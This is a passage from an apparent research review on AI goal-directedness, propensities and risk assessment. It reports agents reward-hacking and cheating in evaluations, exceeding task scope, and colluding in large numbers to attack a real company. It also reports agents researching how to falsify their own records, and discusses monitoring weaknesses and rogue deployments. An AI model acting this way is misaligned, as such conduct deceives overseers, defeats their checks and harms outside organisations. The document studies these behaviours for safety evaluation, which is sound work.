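Under the prompt that urged completion, the reasoning version was worse at the smaller size and better at the larger one. Under the prompt that forbade the conduct, it was slightly worse at both sizes, but with 76 tasks, a gap of one or two percentage points is about one response. Hoscilowicz warns against drawing conclusions from differences of a few points. These results show no consistent sign that reasoning training makes models more instrumental.

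Switching between the two prompts made far more difference than the training did. The same 30B model went from 2.8% to 81.7% with no change in its abilities. Stronger goal pursuit doesn't explain the whole increase, because the urging prompt also encouraged the model to keep control of the resources it needed, which is close to asking for the conduct the judge was checking for.

All of these rates describe what models write rather than what they do. Some of the tasks also use leading questions, so a model that gives the answer being tested for may just be doing as asked. In one task, an AI system has to say how it would deal with sceptics at a climate conference, including any steps "that humans may not immediately notice".

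Alparslan and colleagues' explanation for the fall also may not hold for models that companies train as agents. Breaking a rule can help an agent finish a long job with real tools, whereas it doesn't help a model solve an equation. Training that rewards only finishing the job would reward the violation in those cases.

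## Observed cheating, incidents and safety reviews of frontier models

Experiments such as PropensityBench deliberately put a goal in conflict with a rule. Companies and outside testers have also reported how the strongest models behave in more ordinary tests, and what happened when some agents acted against real organisations. These reports cover newer models and higher stakes, but they control fewer variables, so it is harder to distinguish what a model could do from what it was inclined to do.

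### How often agents cheat

In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of its safety tests. One test measures *reward hacking*, in which an agent gets credit for a task without doing it properly. The tracker lists the share of runs in which each of 20 models cheated on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios.

*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports cheating rates from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Four open-weight models scored between 16.6% and 44.1%, and xAI's Grok 4.7 scored 50.9%. Gray Swan pays for these public tests itself but also sells private evaluations to AI developers.

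In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in a shared cache of software files. It did so by deleting a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and finished without filing a report. The agent may have been determined to free up the space regardless of the consequences, or it may not have bothered to check who needed the file. A very persistent agent and a careless one can both have a high cheating rate, so the rate doesn't measure goal-directedness.

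It also doesn't closely follow general capability, at least among the leading models. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) ranks models on a combined score. The index, which Artificial Analysis (2026) revised in October, gives equal weight to office work, coding, science, and general knowledge and reasoning.

| Model | Capability index, November 2026 | Runs with cheating |
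|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | First | 4.1% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Second, about 62 points | 0.8% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 59 points | 4.1% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 57 points | 1.1% |

The most capable model cheated about five times as often as the second most capable, and as often as a model that scored several points lower on the index. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon scored 60 points, higher than both Opus 5.5 and Sol, yet the Gemini 4 models cheated in 8.0% to 19.5% of runs. The developer seems to matter more than the index score, because the seven models that cheated least all come from OpenAI or Anthropic.

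Twenty models are too few to show whether capability and cheating are related in general. A measured correlation of zero would still have a 95% confidence interval of about −0.44 to 0.44. Even this interval assumes the models are independent, but models from one company share much of their training.

A single scenario can also change a score a lot. A model that cheated in every run of one scenario and in none of the other 24 would score 4%, about the same as Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5. The interval for Opus 5.5 is 1.2% to 7.8%. The order of the best few models is therefore uncertain, but chance can't explain the gap between them and Grok 4.7.

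Greater capability could also have two opposing effects on cheating. A stronger model has less need to cheat because it can do more tasks honestly, but it is also better at finding ways to cheat. In *You cannot allow an AI to break the law*, Ward (2026) describes an experiment in which Palisade Research told models to beat a chess program that was far too strong for them. OpenAI's o3 never won a fair game and hacked the test in 88% of its runs, while the earlier o1-preview tried to hack it in 36%.

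Rogero (2026), in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, argues that more capable models cheat in more sophisticated ways. The measured rate of cheating can still fall, because each cheating run counts the same whether the cheat is crude or elaborate, and testers are more likely to miss elaborate cheats.

### Cheating inside capability tests

Cheating also distorts tests of models' ability. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) gave 22 models 23 cybersecurity tasks under three sets of instructions and audited all 1,518 attempts. Under the ordinary instructions, models passed 41.5% of tasks on average but solved only 26.1% without cheating. Cheating inflated some models' scores as much as fivefold.

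Telling the models to solve the tasks legitimately didn't eliminate cheating. The strictest instructions, which listed the forbidden conduct and warned that cheating meant failure, cut the cheating rate from 33.0% to 8.5%, but eight models still passed some tasks by cheating. In four models, an instruction against cheating made it more common. The models' abilities didn't change, so much of the cheating under ordinary instructions came from a tendency that a few sentences could change.

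The UK government's AI Security Institute found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations in July 2026. It counted a model as cheating if the model went outside the scope of the task or did something the rules explicitly prohibited. The institute had not prompted any model to cheat. An automated monitor looked for violations and may have missed some, so the figures are lower bounds.

When the institute asked the five models afterwards whether they had cheated, they said their conduct was wrong less than half the time, according to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*. By contrast, models in PropensityBench almost always recognised the rule, perhaps because it forbade one named tool, whereas the limits of a hacking exercise leave more to interpret. The institute's models may also have been defending their own past actions.

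### Breaking into a simulated company

A *cyber range* is a simulated computer network that an agent has to break into, usually through a long chain of steps. It is much closer to the situations that worry safety researchers than block-stacking problems are, since those have simple rules and no consequences.

In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the AI Security Institute's 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. The institute then built a harder test, called Zero Energy. *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) explains that security reviewers had checked the design of its network and that nobody had deliberately planted a way in.

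GPT-6.2 Astra broke into a network in all 12 attempts without human help. Its fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11 attempts, and an unrelated infrastructure fault stopped the twelfth, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

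Several conditions made the task easier than a real attack. The institute had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, no security team was defending the network, and a setup error gave the agents a head start. So the result can't show how often the public version would succeed against a well-defended company.

It still bears on danger more directly than a planning score does. In Zero Energy, the model had to find out what the network contained, discover weaknesses that nobody had planted for it, and change its approach when something failed. PDDL tests leave out these parts of planning. A successful attack on a company's network could also do serious damage, unlike a valid plan for stacking 400 blocks.

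Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports a similar gain on a separate test of complete attacks, which requires planning, adaptation and recovery from setbacks. The average success rate rose from 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 59% for GPT-6 Astra. Even without safeguards, GPT-6 Astra solved none of the challenges in the hardest category of another test, which uses real software and hardware. GPT-5.6 Sol also solved none.

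The testers in Zero Energy asked GPT-6.2 Astra to attack, so the results don't show that it is inclined to attack anyone. The same model has the lowest cheating rate on Gray Swan's tracker. OpenAI's definition of a "Critical" cyber capability likewise concerns whether a model can work out how to reach a goal that someone else supplies. One way for a model to qualify is to devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets "given only a high level desired goal".

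Success over several hours requires some goal-directedness, since an agent that gave up after the first few failures would never have got in. GPT-6.2 Astra's twelve successes in a row therefore show that it had enough ability and made enough effort. GPT-5.6 Sol's failures don't show whether it lacked ability or effort.

A low rate of cheating on ordinary tasks also says little about rarer and more serious conduct. In September 2026 the AI Security Institute reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models had. (A supply-chain attack reaches its target by compromising software or services that the target relies on.)

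### When agents left their test environments

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI published its account on 21 July. According to the summary in *Your AIs don't do what you want*, OpenAI was testing GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model on ExploitGym, a benchmark that measures whether a model can find and exploit real vulnerabilities. Both models were running with a reduced tendency to refuse cyber tasks.

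The attack grew out of the agents' assigned task. Investigators from the evaluation group METR spent six days in total at OpenAI studying the agents' records. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents that should have been working in isolation exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and 700 of the agents took part in the attack. They were looking for a general way to fool the benchmark's automatic scorer. METR concluded that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, not to steal the answers.

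This fits the pattern in the shutdown experiments, where an unfinished task led a model to act in ways that nobody wanted. But the agents were pursuing what the benchmark would count as success, which matches the assigned task only loosely. OpenAI wanted to know whether the agents could exploit vulnerabilities, and an agent that fools the scorer gets credit without showing that it can.

METR found that some agents went further from their instructions, taking part in experiments that risked failing their own task to produce information for the group. An agent that cared only about its own score would have had little reason to do that. Nobody had told the agents to help one another, so the group's success looks like an unassigned goal, although it grew out of an assigned one.

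Part of the conduct also came from the agents' mistaken belief that the scorer would check whether they had solved each problem in the intended way. They did extensive research on how to falsify or delete their own records. This belief and their strong pursuit of the goal led to more deception than an accurate belief would have.

The incident also shows the limits of testing agents one at a time. GPT-5.6 Sol never got into Zero Energy, but it was one of the two models OpenAI was running when the agents attacked a real company. METR found that the agents together reached milestones that none could have reached alone.

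Models' tendency to cheat can also change in a group. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments on six frontier models, with 20,111 agents in all. Agents that rarely cheated alone usually did so after seeing a teammate cheat. Of those that saw an accepted cheat, 94% went on to cheat. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

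An agent that sees a teammate's cheat can learn how to cheat as well as follow the example, so some of this increase could come from added ability. Two of Vaid's comparisons suggest that ability isn't the whole explanation. Nearly every agent copied a cheat labelled "accepted", and somewhat fewer copied the same cheat labelled "rejected". On a new problem with no earlier work to copy, 70% of agents cheated again if they had previously seen an accepted cheat, compared with 32% of those that had seen an empty record.

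Anthropic has also disclosed that its agents left test environments and hacked other systems, Reuters reported in December 2026. In a separate incident at the AI Security Institute, agents using OpenAI and Anthropic models took sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations during what the institute called a routine cyber evaluation. In one case they tried to trick a person into running malicious code, according to *UK testers catch OpenAI and Anthropic agents misbehaving in the lab* (Stanciuc, 2026).

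The institute later investigated why Anthropic's Mythos 5 had pursued an unsanctioned supply-chain attack, and described it as an alignment problem. Here too the agents had been given a task. Ward sees the same pattern in the summer's incidents as in the chess games, where a model pursues its given objective by a method nobody meant to allow. That is plausible for Mythos 5, but the fact that it had a task doesn't prove that it attacked in order to complete it. The explanation would have more support if the attack stopped once the agent had what the task required, much as Gemini 2.5 Pro stopped resisting shutdown once it had submitted its answers.

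### Anthropic's risk report and METR's review

Safety reviews use this kind of evidence to judge the risk of catastrophe. Anthropic has published its own assessments since October 2025. The first, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), rated the risk that misaligned actions by Anthropic's models would substantially contribute to a later catastrophe as "very low, but not fully negligible". In its August 2026 report, Anthropic raised its rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings from very low to low. That report covers the period up to 15 July, when Anthropic's most capable model was one it used only internally and rated as slightly more capable overall than Mythos 5.

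METR reviewed that part of the report in October 2026. Its best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. METR gave much less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training.

There is a good case for relying on all three. Suppose, purely for illustration, that there is a 10% chance that a model has a dangerous inclination, a 10% chance that it could carry out a catastrophic plan, and a 10% chance that monitoring would miss it. If these are independent, the combined risk is

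0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001

or 0.1%, even though no single layer is very strong. An assessment of this kind can reasonably reach a low figure without proving that a model is aligned.

Anthropic also deserves credit for publishing evidence against itself. It raised its rating although it thought the evidence could still plausibly support "very low". It also disclosed several failures in its processes, including training directly on misaligned behaviour during a production run and a case of unmonitored agents with unrestricted access to sensitive resources. Zvi's *Anthropic Risk Report* discusses these failures at length.

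But these failures also weaken two of the three layers. Anthropic had exposed models' written reasoning to pressure from grading, which can teach a model to write reasoning that looks good to the grader. That makes the reasoning weaker evidence of whether a model has bad inclinations. Some agents also ran unmonitored, which weakens the monitoring layer directly. METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". After seeing examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, METR thought the monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

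The layers may not be independent either, because a more capable model is better at carrying out a plan and also at hiding an inclination and avoiding a monitor. In the illustration, if evaluators can't rely on the inclination and monitoring layers at all, the bound on the risk rises from 0.1% to 10% and depends only on what the model is able to do.

METR had used similar reasoning about agents inside AI companies. Its *Documented AI Agent Incidents* includes 25 cases in which an agent overstepped its authority and deceived someone. None of these agents took effective steps to disable monitors or erase the evidence, so routine monitoring could have caught them all. METR also considered whether agents could set up a *rogue deployment*, meaning agents that run without permission. Some incidents were nearly as severe as a minimal rogue deployment would require, but the agents' observed abilities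 appeared to fall well short of keeping one going against a determined effort to shut it down.

This kind of reassurance is only as reliable as the ability measurements it is based on, and it needs renewing whenever a company trains a stronger model. METR wasn't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher level of risk.

### Task length as a measure of ability

METR's best-known measure of ability is the *time horizon*, which expresses how long a task an AI agent can complete. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and runs agents on the same tasks. It then fits a curve to the results:

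P(success) = σ(a(log h − log t))

Here t is the time a person takes to do the task, and h is the time horizon, the task length at which the agent has a 50% chance of success. This is the formula from mental testing again, with log h as the ability and log t as the difficulty.

The curve is based only on whether the agent succeeded in each run, so the horizon reflects how much of its ability the agent used as well as how much it had. Suppose an agent that always tries has a horizon of 8 hours, and each doubling of task length lowers its log-odds of success by 1. A second agent has the same ability but abandons one task in five, whatever its length. Its horizon is about 5.6 hours, because its chance of success at that length is 0.8 × 0.63, or 50%. A third agent that always tries but has less ability could have the same horizon as the second.

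In this example, an evaluator could tell the second agent from the third, because the second would also fail about a fifth of the five-minute tasks. But effort may well fall as tasks get longer. Everitt and colleagues found that models took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger job. An agent that worked diligently on short tasks and cut corners only on long ones would produce much the same curve as one that found long tasks too hard.

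Limits on computing also complicate these measurements. The AI Security Institute uses a similar measure for cyber tasks, with a bar of 80% reliability. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that in February 2026 the institute estimated the horizon had been doubling every 4.7 months since late 2024. That estimate assumed a limit of 2.5 million tokens per task. The institute has since found that raising such limits changes the measured capability and how fast the frontier appears to move. An agent may therefore fail a task only because it reached the token limit.

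Underestimating a model's horizon is the worrying error for a safety review that relies on the model's limited capability. If an agent fails long tasks because it stops early, a developer could lengthen its horizon by training it to persist, without teaching it any new skill.

Cheated runs are also hard to score, because counting them as successes credits the agent with work it didn't do, while counting them as failures assumes it couldn't have done the work honestly. METR uses the runs for more than a single score. Its review of an earlier Anthropic report drew on them for impressions of both capabilities and the propensity to cheat (METR, 2026).

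## Arguments over which quantity tracks risk

METR agreed that the risk from Anthropic's models was low, mainly because of what the models couldn't do. Some researchers would start from whether a system pursues goals at all, and others think neither competence nor goal-directedness means much without the other. The choice matters in practice because a rule that applies above a certain level of ability restricts different models than a rule about conduct does.

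### Ability first

The argument for measuring ability rests on two premises. The first is that a model that can't carry out a catastrophic plan won't cause a catastrophe, whatever its inclinations. The second is that ability is easier to test than inclination. If both are true, developers should first find out whether a model could do serious harm, and study its inclinations only if it could.

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) largely follows this order. Google identifies the main ways a model could cause severe harm and, for each, sets a "critical capability level" at the minimum ability a model would need. It also sets some lower levels for significant but not severe harm. If a model reaches none of these levels, Google accepts the risk because the model "should not possess the capabilities required" to contribute substantially to such harm.

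One of the lower levels concerns loss of control. A model reaches it when it can discover and use details of its situation, and get around basic oversight, well enough that Google can't rule out that it will significantly undermine human control. From that point Google can consider propensities, and may still accept a model that it judges very unlikely to have those that would create a material risk.

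OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two thresholds, "High" and "Critical". OpenAI doesn't deploy a model that reaches "High" until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risks. A model that reaches "Critical" also needs safeguards during development, even if OpenAI doesn't plan to release it. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced the first model to reach "Critical", for its ability to find and exploit unknown security flaws without a person guiding each step.

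According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the first version of Anthropic's policy also matched levels of capability to required safeguards, and Anthropic promised to pause if it couldn't put the safeguards in place in time. A later capability threshold, AI R&D-4, required the company to investigate goals as well. Once a model crossed it, Anthropic had to identify the main risks from models pursuing misaligned goals and explain how it had reduced them. In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote the policy around reports that estimate risk across all its deployed models. The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July includes a section on outside review of those reports.

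#### Whether a weak model is a safe one

The first premise is close to a truism for a single model acting alone, but companies sometimes run models together. In the Hugging Face attack, the agents together reached milestones that none could have reached separately. A developer that tested one agent and found it too weak would have wrongly concluded that 1,200 agents working together were also too weak.

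Defenders of the premise can reply that the developer should have tested the whole system, including its tools, computing power and other agents. Google says its tests try to include the additions that people are likely to build around a model. That answers the objection in principle, though testing a thousand agents together costs far more than testing one.

The premise also leaves out accidents. An incompetent agent with control of a power grid could do great damage without any harmful inclination, and more ability might make it safer. Limiting the agent's access would help more here than any threshold of ability.

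#### Whether ability is really easier to test

The safety argument depends on showing that a model lacks an ability, and a failed test is weak evidence of that. It's easier to show that a model has an ability, since one success may be enough.

Inclinations, too, are easier to demonstrate than to rule out. One unprovoked attack shows that a model will sometimes attack, but it takes about 300 runs without misconduct to be 95% confident that the misconduct rate is below 1%. Even then, the result covers only situations like the ones tested, and a model that recognises a test may behave better during it.

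Ability is still easier to rule out than misbehavior, because testers have no comparable way to exhaust the situations in which a model might misbehave. If a model fails a task even with better tools, more time and extra training on it, that is evidence that the model lacks the ability. Tests can therefore show that a model lacks a dangerous ability, provided testers make that effort and leave a margin for what they missed. Google sets "alert thresholds" that should give warning before a model reaches a critical level, and it notes that outsiders may work much harder to draw out a dangerous ability than its own testers did.

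#### When most models pass

A capability threshold can't distinguish between models that are all above it. For example, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Carbon are about equally capable, but the Gemini 4 models cheated far more often in Gray Swan's tests. If both are above the relevant threshold, the threshold can't show which is safer to use.

One reply is to add a higher threshold. The voluntary EU code for the most advanced models requires each developer's scale to include at least one level that its model hasn't reached. But it is hard to keep adding useful levels. Google's highest level for AI research is a model that can fully automate the work of any Google team trying to improve AI capabilities, at about the same cost. It's not obvious what a higher level would measure.

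A better reply is that thresholds are meant to determine when stronger safeguards are due, not to rank models, and they can serve that purpose even if every leading model has passed them. This is a good defence of the companies' frameworks, but it means that thresholds can't distinguish risk among models that have all passed. The remaining differences in risk come from the models' inclinations and the safeguards around them. The companies seem to accept this in practice. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, makes alignment testing and close monitoring of behavior part of how the company uses new models internally.

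### Goal pursuit first

The opposing view is that competence is comparatively safe in a system without goals. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) argue for this view in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*. They say agency has three "pillars": intelligence, affordances (the actions open to a system) and goal-directedness. They claim that a system needs all three to pose the dangers they describe, so removing any one would prevent most kinds of loss of control. They propose keeping intelligence, because it is what makes AI useful, while removing goal-directedness and greatly limiting affordances.

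Bengio and colleagues use "goal-directed" differently from Everitt and colleagues. They apply it to any system that prefers one outcome in the world to another, other things being equal. A chess program qualifies because it prefers winning. A program that sorts images into cats and dogs doesn't qualify if its training only rewards accurate probabilities, but it does if its makers give one class double weight. A language model that only predicts human text doesn't qualify, although the later training that makes it a helpful assistant typically gives it goals.

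By this definition, the travel agent that booked the first flight it found may still have preferences. It would score low on Everitt and colleagues' measure, but if it has preferences, it is not the kind of system that Bengio and colleagues consider safe.

#### A system that only answers questions

Their proposed alternative, Scientist AI, has two parts. The world model generates theories that explain the available data. The other part uses those theories to estimate the probability that a given answer to a question is true. If asked whether a traveller on the 13:00 flight from Porto will reach Tartu by Thursday evening, it would give a very low probability. It wouldn't book anything or prefer that the traveller arrive.

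The safety argument depends on each question having a single correct probability, given the theories and the data. A system trained to output that probability would not be free to choose an answer for its effect on the world. More computing power should also bring its answers closer to the correct probability. Bengio and colleagues contrast this with agents, for which they expect more computing power to make loss of control more likely and more damaging.

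#### Objections that the proposal has to meet

Bengio and colleagues themselves raise several of the main difficulties, including that people could misuse a system that has no goals. A user could supply the goal, for example by asking how to make a biological weapon or how to word propaganda for a particular group of voters. The claim about the three pillars covers loss of control, but much of what AI companies test for is misuse.

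Someone could also turn the system into an agent with a short program that repeatedly prompts it for what an agent would do next to reach some goal, carries out the answer and reports what happened. Together, the program and the system would pursue a goal, although neither does so alone. Bengio and colleagues propose having another copy of the system check each question and answer, and withhold any answer whose estimated risk of harm is too high. That would work for a service whose owner wants the check, but it wouldn't stop someone who had obtained the system and left the check out. Bengio and colleagues say that technical measures need support from laws and treaties.

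Real training only approximates the single correct answer, and the errors could leave room for an unintended agenda. A forecast can also change what it predicts, as when a published election forecast affects who votes. To reduce these risks, the system would keep no memory between questions, and its training would not depend on its effects in the real world. Users could also ask it about an imagined world in which it doesn't exist, so that its own influence doesn't affect the answer. These precautions are sensible, but it is still a conjecture that they would work at very high levels of ability.

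Companies have strong commercial reasons to build agents. Bengio and colleagues accept that many will build them anyway, and suggest using Scientist AI to check the actions that agents propose.

The argument gives a good reason to build some systems without goals. It is less useful for monitoring the agents that companies already sell, all of which receive goals from their users. Comparing those agents requires knowing whether agents that pursue their goals more fully are more dangerous, which doesn't follow from a comparison between having goals and having none. The available measurements don't help much either, since the best models of 2025 were already close to the maximum on Everitt and colleagues' score.

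### Whether pursuing a goal fully includes respecting its limits

Suppose the traveller asks for a ticket under 400 euros and also tells the agent to give only true personal details. An agent that enters a false date of birth then fails at its assigned goal, so a more goal-directed agent should be less likely to lie. More generally, strong goal-directedness could make an agent safer if the limits are part of its instructions.

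Some of the evidence fits this. Gemini 2.5 Pro complied with shutdown in all 1,000 runs once its instructions clearly gave shutdown priority. In the trading simulation, agents with more explicit goals were much better at resisting pressure to do something else.

Bengio and colleagues would reply that nobody can write down every limit. They compare instructions to laws, which people with enough at stake can often obey to the letter while defeating their purpose. A small ambiguity may do no harm when a weak agent considers a few plans, but a stronger agent can search far more and is more likely to find one that exploits the ambiguity. A model may also have learned a slightly different goal in training from the one its developer intended, and the more fully it pursues that goal, the worse the outcome.

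An agent doesn't have to treat unstated limits as loopholes. A good human assistant knows without being told not to lie to an airline. But an agent can know a limit without treating it as part of the goal. In PropensityBench, models almost always answered correctly that they weren't allowed to use the forbidden tool, and many used it anyway. An agent can score high on goal pursuit whether or not it respects limits, so an evaluator has to measure respect for limits separately.

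### Measuring both

Toby Shevlane and colleagues argued in 2023 that developers should test both whether a model has dangerous capabilities and whether it is inclined to use them for harm. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues likewise say that sufficient capability and certain propensities together raise risk. Carlsmith's definition of agentic planning had already combined an ability with a disposition, but on this view the two should be measured separately.

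#### The EU code

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (general-purpose AI), published in 2025, is the best-known official document to take this approach. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, called the code's safety chapter the clearest statement so far of how the EU expects developers to test and secure their most advanced models. The chapter has separate lists for capabilities (14), propensities (10), and circumstances such as access to tools and the level of human oversight.

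The code doesn't define "goal-pursuing", which it lists in the same entry as harmful resistance to goal modification and "power-seeking". Its later description of loss of control mentions the other two but not goal pursuit, which also suggests that ordinary diligence isn't the concern. The list of propensities also includes "lack of performance reliability", which might cover an agent that books a flight without checking the coach. Read this way, the code treats both stubborn and careless agents as possible sources of risk.

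Developers who sign the code agree to evaluate both capabilities and propensities, and to update their reports if either changes materially. But the levels they use to decide whether a risk is acceptable must be "defined in terms of model capabilities, and may additionally incorporate model propensities", so a developer could comply with levels based on capabilities alone. The code treats the two differently partly because the underlying law, the EU's AI Act, defines systemic risk as a risk specific to "high-impact capabilities". The code also requires the levels to be measurable, which is harder to achieve for propensities.

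#### Multiplying competence by tendency

A simple calculation shows how the two quantities combine. Suppose that a model gets an opportunity to do some particular harm. It succeeds if it is able to do the harm and goes ahead, so

risk = competence × tendency to proceed

where both factors are probabilities. The numbers below are purely illustrative. Model A is highly able but almost never proceeds, while model B is weak but proceeds one time in ten.

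| Case | Competence | Tendency | Risk per opportunity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.009 |
| Model B | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.010 |
| A with perfect competence | 1.0 | 0.01 | 0.010 |
| A with B's tendency | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.090 |
| B with A's competence | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.090 |
| B with A's tendency | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.001 |

The two models are almost equally risky, but an evaluator who measured only competence would think A nine times as dangerous as B, and one who measured only tendency would think B ten times as dangerous as A.

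The table also shows why each side can be right about different models. A is already so competent that further gains in competence could raise its risk by only about a ninth, whereas a change in its tendency could raise it a hundredfold. For B, either factor could raise the risk as much as tenfold. Across a group of models, the quantity that varies most proportionally is the one that best tracks risk. That was probably competence when most models were too weak to do serious harm, but tendency is likely to matter more among models that are all capable of it.

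The table doesn't include how often an opportunity comes up. A risk of 0.009 per opportunity gives a 60% chance of at least one success over 100 independent opportunities. Companies run very large numbers of agents, so even a rare tendency can matter a great deal once the agents are able to act on it.

#### Why the two factors aren't independent

The calculation for B with A's competence assumed that B's tendency to proceed would stay the same as B became more able, which may be false. Bengio and colleagues argue that an agent with harmful goals would have reason to hide them while it was too weak to succeed, and to act on them once it could win. In that case, training B to a competence of 0.9 might also raise its tendency to proceed, for example to 0.3. Its risk would then be 0.27, three times the figure in the table.

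In general, the correct formula is

P(harm) = P(able) × P(proceeds, given that it is able)

and the second factor can differ a lot from the rate at which a weaker model proceeds in tests.

Ability also affects how well testers can measure a tendency. A model that can tell a test from real use may behave well only in the test, so a fall in observed misconduct could mean that the model has improved or that it has learned to recognise tests. Greater ability can also reduce misconduct, since a model that can finish a task honestly has less reason to cheat.

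Tendencies also affect measured ability. Training an agent to persist can raise its competence score without teaching it any new skill, and the same persistence might make it more likely to break a rule. The training would then raise both factors, and an evaluator who attributed the higher score entirely to ability would underestimate the new risk.

### A tendency that can be too weak or too strong

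The product treats more of either factor as more dangerous. That suits a tendency to proceed with harm, but not goal-directedness, since a user wants an agent to persist up to a point. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues' band model, published in February 2026, handles this better, because success rises steadily with ability but requires a propensity to lie between the limits L and U. With its scaling factor written out, the formula for a propensity is

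P(success) = σ(a′(θ − L)) · σ(a′(U − θ)) / σ(a′r)²

Here r is half the width of the band, (U − L)/2, and a′ = a + e^(1/r) − 1 sets how steeply the curve falls at the edges. Dividing by σ(a′r)² makes the curve's maximum 1. The steeper slope for narrow bands keeps the chance of success near 50% at L and U.

Romero-Alvarado and colleagues explain the need for these adjustments with two choices between pots of money. In the first, a red pot holds 100 dollars and a blue pot holds 101. In the second, the red pot still holds 100 dollars, but the blue pot holds 200. A slight preference for red is enough to make someone pick the smaller sum in the first choice, but it would take a strong preference in the second. But someone who always takes the larger sum gets both right, so a narrower band shouldn't reduce the best possible score.

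We can apply the formula to the trip from Porto with invented numbers for persistence, on a scale from −3 to 3. The agent needs a level of at least about −1 to check the coach timetable, and above about 2 it tends to lie about the traveller's age to get under the budget. With a = 1, the band is 3 wide, r is 1.5 and a′ is about 1.95. For comparison, the middle column of the table shows an ordinary test of ability with difficulty 0.

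| Level θ | Success on a test of ability | Acceptable booking, by persistence |
|---|---|---|
| −2 | 12% | 14% |
| −1 | 27% | 55% |
| 0.5 | 62% | 100% |
| 2 | 88% | 55% |
| 3 | 95% | 14% |

The careless agent at −2 and the stubborn one at 3 have the same success rate, although the first needs more persistence and the second needs less. Counting only acceptable bookings therefore wouldn't distinguish them. That would require tasks with different bands, such as one where a lack of persistence causes failure but lying offers no advantage.

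#### How much propensities add to predictions

Romero-Alvarado and colleagues trained a classifier to predict which questions a model would get right, to test whether information about propensities improved the predictions. They first gave it ratings of how much each question required each of 18 abilities, then added ratings for propensities. They scored the classifier by the probability that it would rank a question the model got right above one it got wrong, so random guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1.

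On 360 questions, half of which had no answer in the supplied text, the classifier's average score for models without an induced bias was 0.673 using abilities alone. It rose to 0.689 when the tendency to answer without knowing was added, and to 0.693 with all four propensities. Propensities were also tested on six existing tests not designed around a propensity, including a law school admission test. When the classifier had trained on questions from the same tests, propensities added only 0.0015, which could easily be chance. When it had to predict results on a test it hadn't seen, they added 0.019 on average and helped for 10 of the 12 models.

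The improvements are small, but the last one is useful because safety evaluators also have to predict behavior in situations they haven't tested. However, the classifier predicted correct answers to questions, not harmful actions. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues expect propensities to matter more for agents on long tasks, but they left such agents for later work.

Their experiments also showed that a prompt can easily change a propensity. They asked each model to adopt levels of a propensity from −3 to 3, and the requested and measured levels correlated at 0.9 or higher for most combinations of model and propensity. There were exceptions, such as one model that hardly responded when asked to be more or less introverted. A propensity score therefore applies to a model under particular instructions, and evaluators need to repeat the test under the instructions that a company or user actually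 gives.

#### The battery and the missing scale

In October 2026, Romero and colleagues extended this method by releasing a battery of 8,376 test items for 28 propensities, grouped under survival, needs, personality, influence and values. The battery has no scale for goal-directedness. The closest scales are conscientiousness, with 72 items, and need for achievement, with 216, while half of the scales have 420 each. Romero and colleagues haven't yet used the battery to measure any model, and they leave the study of agents to future research.

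Adding goal-directedness would also require a different kind of item. Each item in the current battery has an acceptable range that extends to one end of the scale, so it can detect too much of a tendency or too little, but not both. A test of goal-directedness would need some tasks like the Porto booking, where an agent can fail by giving up too early or by refusing to accept that no honest fare exists. Romero and colleagues invite others to propose new scales, but warn that some candidates may turn out to be capabilities. A goal-directedness test would measure a capability if it counted only whether the agent reached its goal.
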